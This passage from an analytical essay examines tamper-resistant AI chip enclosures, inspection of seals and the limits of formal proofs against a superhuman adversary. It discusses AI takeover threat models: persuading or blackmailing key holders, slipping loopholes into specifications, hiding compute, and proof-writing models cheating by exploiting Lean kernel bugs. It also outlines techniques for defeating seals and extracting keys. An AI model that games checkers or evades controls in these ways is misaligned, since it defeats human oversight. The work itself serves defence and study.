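Large enclosures also contain more parts that can break. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If hardware problems caused about 300 of the interruptions, the rate was roughly 0.13 per chip per year, which would mean about nine a year in a sealed rack of 72 chips. Restarting the machine would fix some of them, but the operator could not open the rack to repair the others.

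The operator could install spare chips in each rack and leave the broken ones in place. This works better where every chip connects to a central switch, as in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, than in Google's grid-like networks, where data may have to pass through a chip that has failed. The operator could also let engineers in under supervision, but that would bring back the maintenance problem that IBM solved by sealing the core. Fans, pumps and power supplies could stay outside the boundary, as the 4758's batteries did.

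### False alarms and deliberate ones

Making an alarm more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms. In security modules, this trade-off is hardest for temperature alarms. *Physical Tamper Resistance* notes that freight in aircraft holds often cools to −40 °C, while a module that protects itself against freezing may erase its keys at −20 °C. Anderson's group bought some modules on eBay that were dead when they arrived. O'Gara and colleagues suggest shipping AI chips under controlled conditions with a continuous power supply, much as firms ship refrigerated food.

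Rare false alarms might be tolerable in use. If 10,000 chips each have their own enclosure, and each enclosure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm per year, the owner would lose about ten chips a year, far fewer than have ordinary hardware problems. If each enclosure held 72 chips and had the same false alarm rate, the average loss would be the same, but most years would have no loss and an occasional alarm would destroy 72 chips at once.

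This calculation assumes the alarms are independent, but a cooling failure, an earthquake or a faulty sensor design could set off many at once. An erased key is a modest loss if a trusted body can inspect the chip and install a new key, but a destroyed chip cannot be repaired.

Permanent disablement is nevertheless necessary if the enclosure is meant to stop an owner who no longer cares about being caught. Erasing the keys is not enough, because a GPU can work without them. There are several ways to go further:

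- **Antifuses.** These are tiny connections that a high voltage closes permanently. A maker could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip, and the tamper response would set them to a pattern that prevents it from working. The maker has to plan this when designing the chip.
- **Excess voltage.** Charged capacitors beside the chip discharge into its critical circuits. This needs only simple additional circuits, so it could be fitted to existing designs.
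- **Heat.** A thin layer of nanothermite, a fast-burning powder, destroys the silicon when a small electrical pulse ignites it.
- **Missing information.** The chip depends on calibration values or on reprogrammable circuits, and the response deletes them. This is the gentlest method, but an attacker who has copied the information can put it back.

A destructive response also increases the danger from vandals that Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged, because anyone who sets off the alarms destroys the chips. A saboteur inside the building could do this with a drill or heat, but could also damage the chips directly. A remote trigger would be far more dangerous, because it could disable thousands of chips in different places at once. Petrie and colleagues therefore want the tamper circuit completely separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to activate it through the network.

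Separation doesn't prevent every remote attack. If an enclosure disables its chip when the battery is nearly empty, an attacker can destroy every chip protected this way at a site by cutting off the electricity for long enough. If it does nothing when the battery runs out, the owner can wait until then to tamper with the chip. O'Gara and colleagues propose a larger battery outside the security boundary and a smaller one inside, with a delay before the response to allow for maintenance. This gives an honest operator time to act, but the designer must still choose what happens when both batteries run down. A key-generating enclosure helps because it protects the encrypted firmware without power and can start again when the electricity returns.

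Petrie and Aarne also consider sabotage by the states that help to build the system, any of which might hide a trigger in the enclosure or a fault that makes calculations slightly wrong. Nvidia raised a similar objection to compulsory "kill switches" in August 2025, arguing that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. The objection is strong against a switch that anyone can operate remotely, but weaker against a circuit that acts only when somebody cuts into the box, provided outsiders can check that it does nothing else.

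### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Showing that tampering has occurred is cheaper than responding to it, and carries no risk of destroying a data centre. Petrie and Aarne, who borrow the idea from nuclear material monitoring, estimate that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI hardware would take two to ten person-years.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory tested well over a hundred kinds of seal, including some used for nuclear safeguards, and defeated them with simple methods. Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it without the inspector noticing. A practised person working alone typically needed a few minutes at most, often with tools that cost only a few dollars. Many of the attacks could be countered cheaply, but only if inspectors knew what to look for.

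Even at a few minutes per seal, altering thousands of servers under cameras and in front of colleagues would still be difficult. Petrie and Aarne note that dozens of employees took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and they expect the risk of whistleblowers to keep a company's circumvention team small. A state could use hundreds of people. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI data centres, which offers some precedent for modifying hardware on an industrial scale.

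Inspectors can examine a random sample, as they would when looking for factory trojans. If 1% of the devices have been altered and inspectors always recognise an altered device, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300. If they recognise an altered device only with probability d, they need a sample about 1/d times as large for the same confidence.

| Chance of recognising an altered device | Chance of finding one among 300 if 1% are altered | Inspections for 95% confidence if 1% are altered | Inspections for 95% confidence if 30% are altered |
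|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 | 9 |
| 50% | 78% | 598 | 19 |
| 10% | 26% | 2,995 | 99 |
| 0% | 0% | No number is enough | No number is enough |

Johnston's results make the last row plausible. The other rows assume that each altered device gives the inspectors a separate chance to notice something. If the owner can replace seals undetectably, every altered device will pass inspection, however large the sample. A regulator can guard against this by combining different kinds of evidence, such as a seal, a camera recording and the electrical properties of the enclosure, so that one trick doesn't defeat all of them. It can also hire people to alter some devices secretly and count how many the inspectors find, which gives an estimate of d for the tricks those people know.

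Inspectors can also mistake untouched devices for tampered ones. If they do this with 1% of untouched devices, a sample of 300 will produce about three false alarms, as many as the genuine cases in the example. Someone then has to open the suspected enclosures to check, which may destroy them.

The last column shows how much easier large violations are to discover. An owner who wants to use 3,000 of 10,000 chips for forbidden training has to alter 30% of them, and even mediocre inspectors would probably discover the tampering after 100 inspections. An owner who needs to open only one device to steal a shared key could report it as lost, so inspectors should treat a missing device as a possible violation. Unlike inspecting a chip for factory alterations, these inspections leave the device working, so inspectors could examine all 10,000 in a year at about 27 a day.

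Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying what an owner has done, because an owner who wants to appear honest has something to lose from a broken seal. It doesn't restrain an owner who no longer cares about appearing honest. A state that leaves a treaty can expel the inspectors and cut every seal in the country, and its chips will still work. Only packaging that disables the chips when it detects tampering would prevent this, and it would have to work against specialists who could afford to ruin many chips while learning to defeat it. If each chip cost $30,000, a state that sacrificed 1,000 of them to find a reliable way through the enclosure would spend $30 million, and could then use the method on the rest.

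## Whether any guarantee can hold against a superhuman adversary

People carried out the attacks described so far, mostly in small teams with modest budgets. Tegmark and Omohundro want protection against a superintelligent adversary that outperforms the best human experts at every kind of attack, and they argue that only proof can provide it. Their argument works for a mathematical description of a chip, but it is much weaker for the chip itself.

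### The argument from completeness

The argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, not his better-known incompleteness theorem. Under the completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, since even the largest computer has only finitely many states. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.

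A property that can't be proven from the axioms may still hold on the real computer. It fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure need not be the computer in question. For example, if the axioms describe a gate but leave out its debugging port, the property fails in an imaginary chip whose port bypasses the checker. The property therefore has no proof, even if the port on the real chip is disconnected.

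If the axioms specify every state and every step of a finite machine, there is either a proof that the machine can't reach a forbidden state or an attack, which is a path that leads to one. Showing this doesn't require Gödel's theorem, because one can list all the states the machine can reach and check whether any is forbidden.

For example, a tiny gate might have three bits: A (the checker has approved the program), R (the program is running) and D (debugging is on). All three start at 0, and the forbidden states are those with R = 1 and A = 0. The gate accepts three commands:

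- "Check" sets A to 1.
- "Start" sets R to 1, but only if A = 1.
- "Debug" sets D to 1 and resets A to 0.

The sequence check, start, debug puts the gate in the forbidden state A = 0, R = 1, D = 1. If the designer changes "debug" so that it also stops the program, the gate can reach only six of its eight states. Listing those six proves that the gate cannot enter either of the two forbidden states.

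A GPU has far too many states to check one by one, so an engineer who can't find a shorter proof of safety doesn't know whether the design has a flaw or is safe but has no proof short enough to write out.

An adversary may also be unable to find a violation that exists. Suppose a lock opens for a random 256-bit key. Someone without the key could still open it with a lucky guess, so an absolute guarantee would be false. But an attacker who made 10¹⁸ guesses a second for ten billion years would have only about a 3 in 10⁴² chance of success, and intelligence doesn't help with guessing a random number. The useful theorem about this lock is a limit on the probability of failure, and Tegmark and Omohundro list methods for proving such limits among their challenge problems.

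The public key in a digital signature scheme poses a mathematical problem whose solution would let an attacker forge signatures. Nobody has proved that this problem is hard for any scheme in common use. Cryptographers prove only that a forger could also solve some other problem that they believe to be hard, and a superhuman mathematician might solve that one. Secure boot, attestation and the hybrid design in which a laboratory checks the proof and signs the program all depend on such beliefs. A checker in ROM that reads the whole proof would need signatures only to accept changes to its policy.

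### Whether physics can supply the model

The completeness argument covers a real chip only if the chip satisfies the axioms. A memory chip vulnerable to Rowhammer violates the axiom that memory changes only when a program writes to it, so theorems that use this axiom do not apply to the chip.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the 2023 paper, generalizes this objection, arguing that proofs are about systems of symbols, not the world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The tool did not cover defective transistors, short circuits or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to programming. Dickson expects formal methods to provide, at best, guarantees about rough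 approximations of the world over short periods.

Omohundro replies that physicists already know the relevant laws. He relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in everyday life. Carroll's claim covers energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. To get outside this range, an attacker would need something like the Large Hadron Collider, which is 27 kilometres around. Omohundro adds that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones.

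Nor does a proof have to simulate every movement of a system. Omohundro's example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, position x and velocity v, and the spring has stiffness k, then

m dv/dt = −kx.

The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx². Its rate of change is v(m dv/dt + kx), which is zero, so E never changes. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight always stays within a distance

√(2E/k)

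of the centre. Anyone can build a wall just beyond that distance and know that the weight will never hit it.

Suppose a weight on a spring of stiffness k has energy E, and an adversary can push it but can add no more than energy W. The weight will stay within √(2(E + W)/k) of its resting position, however the adversary times the pushes. A similar theorem about a chip would hold against any intelligence, but only if its assumptions were true of the real chip. The spring theorem assumes a reliable limit on W and a force proportional to displacement at every distance, whereas real springs stiffen and break.

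Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that the levels of physics connect so neatly. He says that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, fluids and semiconductors, usually take them from experiments, and overbuild to suppress effects they cannot model. He argues that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict the forms that ice takes under high pressure. He thinks formal verification will fail because of this gap between the levels.

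Another participant in the discussion, who had worked on molecular simulation, defended the physics, arguing that each simplification leaves out something known and that a physicist can check whether it matters. But this participant probably agreed with Habryka about formal verification, and gave an example that concerns chips. The band gap of a semiconductor is the energy that frees an electron to carry current, and every transistor depends on it. For decades, the main practical way to calculate it from basic physics gave values that were too small.

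The history of hardware attacks partly supports both sides. Voltage glitches, leaking memory cells and radio emissions all obey well-known physical laws, so Omohundro is right that unknown physics is not the main danger. But these attacks succeeded because designers relied on simplified models of the hardware, in which every instruction executes and memory keeps its contents. Designers can know the laws of physics without knowing which of these assumptions an attacker can violate.

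Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a system safe according to a model of the world only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate. He would rather put the effort into threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why. Omohundro answered that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, so any approach that works against powerful AI has to include proofs.

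A chip seems to need both threat modelling and proof, because a proof can't expose a flaw like Fabricked if nobody has thought to model the memory routing.

Some physical limits hold regardless of the adversary's intelligence. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer to an unpredictable challenge comes back within a millisecond, whatever produced it is at most 150 kilometres away. This would give a regulator better evidence of a chip's location than a satellite signal, which an owner can fake. But it locates only the key that signed the answer, and that key may have been copied out of the chip.

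### Detecting every physically possible attack

Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that a device would detect every physically possible attack. They imagine sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and a precise contract specifying when the device warns other devices and when it deletes its data. The proof would also require solving two of their other challenge problems, which are to set limits on the error that comes from treating a physical object as a computation and to design sensors whose readings are provably reliable.

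Such a proof would need at least four parts:

- a model of everything an attacker can do to the device from outside;
- a theorem that some sensor reacts to each harmful action before the attacker gains a secret or control;
- a theorem that any disturbance too weak to set off a sensor is also too weak to do harm;
- a theorem that the sensors and the erasure circuit keep working during the attack.

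Proving that weak disturbances are harmless looks especially hard. Suppose an alarm goes off when the supply voltage changes by more than 50 millivolts. The designer would have to show that every smaller change is harmless, whatever its shape, at any temperature, and however often the attacker repeats it. The designer can't simply lower the threshold, because ordinary electrical noise would then set off the alarm.

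Some attacks may give sensors nothing to detect. For example, a receiver outside the enclosure can record the chip's radio emissions with almost no effect on the chip. The designer has to prove that too little information escapes for such an attack to succeed, so the goal has to be preventing or detecting every attack, rather than detection alone.

No complete device seems to have a published proof of this kind. The closest results, described earlier, include programs that survive one skipped instruction and circuits that erase themselves if an attacker alters a limited number of wires. Each starts with a list of what the attacker may do, and nobody has derived such a list from the laws of physics and shown that it is complete.

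### Proofs against a stated class of adversary

Cryptographers usually define a class of adversaries and prove that none of them can succeed. Gennaro, Lysyanskaya and colleagues (2004) applied this approach to tampering in *Algorithmic Tamper-Proof (ATP) Security*. Their attacker cannot read a device's secret key, but can change it with any function that a computer can feasibly calculate, then watch what the device does with the altered key. They proved that security against this attacker is impossible in the most general setting.

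An attacker who can change individual bits of a signing key can learn the whole key one bit at a time. The attacker sets the first bit to 0 and asks the device for a signature. If the signature is still valid, the bit was already 0. If not, it was 1, and the attacker changes it back. The attacker then repeats this for every other bit. Shen and Qin's bit-by-bit attack on AMD's fuses works on the same principle.

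Gennaro and colleagues then add two things to the device: the ability to destroy its own secret, and a public key that the attacker can read but not change. The manufacturer signs the stored secret, and the device checks this signature before each use. If the check fails, the device erases everything. The attacker can still learn something from the moment of erasure. But N attempts can end in only N + 1 ways, so they reveal at most

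log₂(N + 1)

bits. A million attempts would reveal about 20 bits of a 256-bit key. This assumes that the attacker has no other correctly signed secret to put in its place.

The theorem holds for any attacker in the class, no matter how intelligent. But attackers in the class can change only the stored secret, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who uses a voltage glitch to skip the signature check.

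Other proofs assume other classes of attacker, and small differences between them matter. In the self-erasing circuits of *Private Circuits II*, the attacker changes the values on wires. Later theorists showed that an attacker who changes what the logic gates compute is strictly stronger. In *On the (Im)Possibility of Tamper-Resilient Cryptography*, the attacker has a probability p of being able to interfere with each random bit a device uses, and can then break any encryption scheme with probability p. This matters for masking, which needs new random bits in every run.

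In 2004 Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a theory of leakage in which data leaks only when a chip computes with it. Many proofs have used this assumption, but it fails when someone freezes a memory chip and reads its contents after the power is off.

Some proofs assume tamper-proof hardware. If two parties who distrust each other can exchange tamper-proof devices, they can carry out any joint computation securely, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. These proofs are a good reason to want such devices, but they do not show how to build them.

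A good theorem can allow for an adversary that is faster and better at mathematics than any person. The greater danger is probably an attack that the theorem doesn't cover because the designers didn't think of it. Human researchers have found many such attacks, including Rowhammer and reading keys through a processor's own energy meter, and a superhuman researcher would presumably find more.

In a research-grant summary on Grantome, a group of cryptographers accepted that nobody can predict everything an attacker might do, so they wanted to assume as little as possible about the attacker's limits. This is sensible, but the impossibility result of Gennaro and colleagues shows that some limits must be assumed, because nothing is secure against an attacker who can do anything to the device.

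Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, instead proposes physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of the software. Young also argues that any specification of an outside concept as ambiguous as "harm" must be incomplete. A slow cable could serve as a physical limit. If a data centre's only outside connection carries a million bits a second, sending out 100 gigabytes of weights takes more than nine days, whatever software runs inside. An intelligent system could still do a good deal of harm with a much shorter message, or find a way to send data without the cable.

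### AI systems that find flaws

In 2026 people using AI systems found flaws in a proof checker, the part of the proposal that seemed safest. The proof language Lean relies on a kernel, a central program that checks every proof. In July, Lean (2026) announced that Patrick Hulin had found a kernel bug with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, but it could then make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. This attack would not work on a chip that receives a finished proof as data.

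A second bug, announced six days later, was more serious. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar had produced and published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof because it failed to check one part of a definition. Lean's developers warned that the bug could get a false proof past even Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that might be dishonest.

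The false proof also passed a slightly old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. According to the developers' account, reposted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, and the proof was built so that the old nanoda accepted the part the kernel never inspected. Someone had reported and fixed the nanoda bug a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

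This weakens the case for using several checkers but does not destroy it. An attacker can design a proof that combines a flaw in one checker with a flaw in the other. Separate programs are also not always independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its design was copied from the kernel.

The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report, which they could not have done for a checker in a chip's ROM. But the faulty code handled an elaborate feature for defining data types, which simpler logics such as Metamath's do not have. The bug is a good argument for putting the simplest possible checker in a chip, even if proofs get longer as a result.

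Other results concern the software around a proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described another false proof that Lean appeared to accept. The security firm was using GPT-5.6 to review code when it found the bug, which was outside the kernel, in a function that splits text.

In April, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reported a test of a data-compression program verified in Lean. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped run the program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. The test found no memory errors in the program itself in 105 million runs, according to jmason.ie (2026), which quotes the results. It did find two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code beneath every Lean program. This is good evidence that proofs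 are valuable and that the layers under them matter.

AI has also helped find flaws in bootloaders, the programs that start an operating system. In 2025 Microsoft used its Security Copilot to search several open-source ones. TechRadar's *Microsoft has its AI-powered Security Copilot discover a whole host* reports 11 flaws in GRUB2, which many Linux machines use, and nine in two bootloaders for smaller devices. Some of the flaws could let an attacker bypass secure boot, according to SC Media's *Microsoft touts bug finds from Security Copilot*. The tool's help was useful but not superhuman. Microsoft estimated that it saved its researchers about a week.

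There is less evidence about the processors themselves. *μRL* (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and found instruction sequences that leak data through speculative execution on Intel processors. It used a specialised search program, not a general AI system that designed its own attack.

People directed the work in all these cases, so the results don't measure what an AI system could do alone. They do show that AI can already help people find flaws in checkers, runtimes and boot code.

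### Repairs and forecasts

AI systems can also repair flaws. In the August 2025 final of a contest held by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automatic security systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 genuine flaws and repaired 11. All these flaws were in software, where a repair takes effect as soon as the owner installs it.

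Most of the larger claims about defence are forecasts. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* predicts that AI will make formal verification cheap enough for defenders to rule out whole classes of vulnerability by proof. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* quotes Rob McHenry of DARPA, who argued that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. Both companies sell verification services. Runtime Verification also mentions a Beneficial AI Foundation project to verify the messaging program Signal in Lean, whose results will be better evidence than any forecast.

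Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, reports that Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects AI systems to keep exploiting kernel bugs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two people bet on whether AI models trained to write proofs will learn to cheat by exploiting such bugs. The one who bets that they will argues that training by reward regularly produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on formal proofs. If this forecast is right, the AI that writes proofs for a chip might attack the checker without anyone asking it to.

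In *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, Arteris, which sells technology to chip designers, says it expects AI to change chip security differently than it has changed software security, partly because models have few open chip designs to learn from. A manufacturer could get around this shortage by training a model on its private designs, which outside attackers would not have unless they stole them.

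When a flaw is found matters more for hardware than for software, because the designer may be unable to correct a chip after it is manufactured. If an AI system finds a flaw before manufacture, the designer can correct it in every chip, but a flaw found later mostly helps attackers. Attackers can also search with better AI systems than the designer had, for as long as the chip is in service, so a chip designed in 2027 and still running in 2032 would have to withstand the AI of 2032.

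### Ways around the chip

An adversary may find it easier to persuade people than to break the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AGIs to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they want provable contracts, rather than small groups of people, to control dangerous equipment. But someone still has to write the contracts and approve changes to them. In flexHEG, a design for secure AI chips, Petrie and Aarne would require a sufficient number of named parties to approve each update.

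Suppose an update needs the approval of 5 out of 7 key holders, and an adversary can win over each of them independently with the same probability. The adversary must win over 5 to get a harmful policy approved, but only 3 to block a necessary correction.

| Chance of winning over each key holder | Chance of approving a harmful policy | Chance of blocking a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% | 2.6% |
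| 30% | 2.9% | 35% |
| 50% | 23% | 77% |

Spreading the keys among several people protects very well against an adversary who rarely manages to persuade a key holder, but much less against a very persuasive one. The chances of persuading each holder also stop being independent if one false report or forged document convinces several of them at once.

The adversary might also corrupt the specification, especially if people write it with AI help, as Tegmark and Omohundro intend. An adversarial AI system could propose a rule that looks complete but contains a loophole, then supply a valid proof that a harmful program satisfies the rule.

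Even people writing a policy in good faith would struggle to cover damage to other systems. One participant in the debate over the proposal gives the example of a program that sends ordinary-looking requests to a database server and triggers an unknown bug there. To rule this out, the policy would need an exact description of that server and every other system the program might contact. The policy could instead forbid all network access, but that would make the program much less useful.

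The restrictions also don't apply to chips made without them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the necessary hardware to all leading AI chips would take 1 to 4 years from when a manufacturer starts serious work. They add the 2.7 to 3.9 years that an older generation stays useful for the most advanced work, which gives 3.7 to 7.9 years before restricted chips displace the others at the frontier. If a manufacturer had started in October 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034.

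This estimate assumes that the total amount of AI hardware keeps growing fast, so that new chips soon outnumber old ones. If growth slows, the older chips will matter for longer. Devices fitted to existing chips could shorten the wait, but would be easier to disconnect. The old chips will still work after 7.9 years, though they will be too slow or too few to compete at the frontier, and a dangerous AI system may not need to be at the frontier. A law that covered only data-centre chips would miss models small enough to run on a phone, which Omohundro himself has suggested might become powerful enough to cause harm.

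Another participant in the debate suggested that an AI trying to take over could build its own computers somewhere hidden, perhaps underground. Omohundro agreed that hidden systems could be a huge problem. His long-term design works only if every AI runs on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. He suggests a network of sensors that provably report nothing unless they detect a specified situation, so that rival states might allow them on their territory. He says he doesn't yet understand well how such a network would work.
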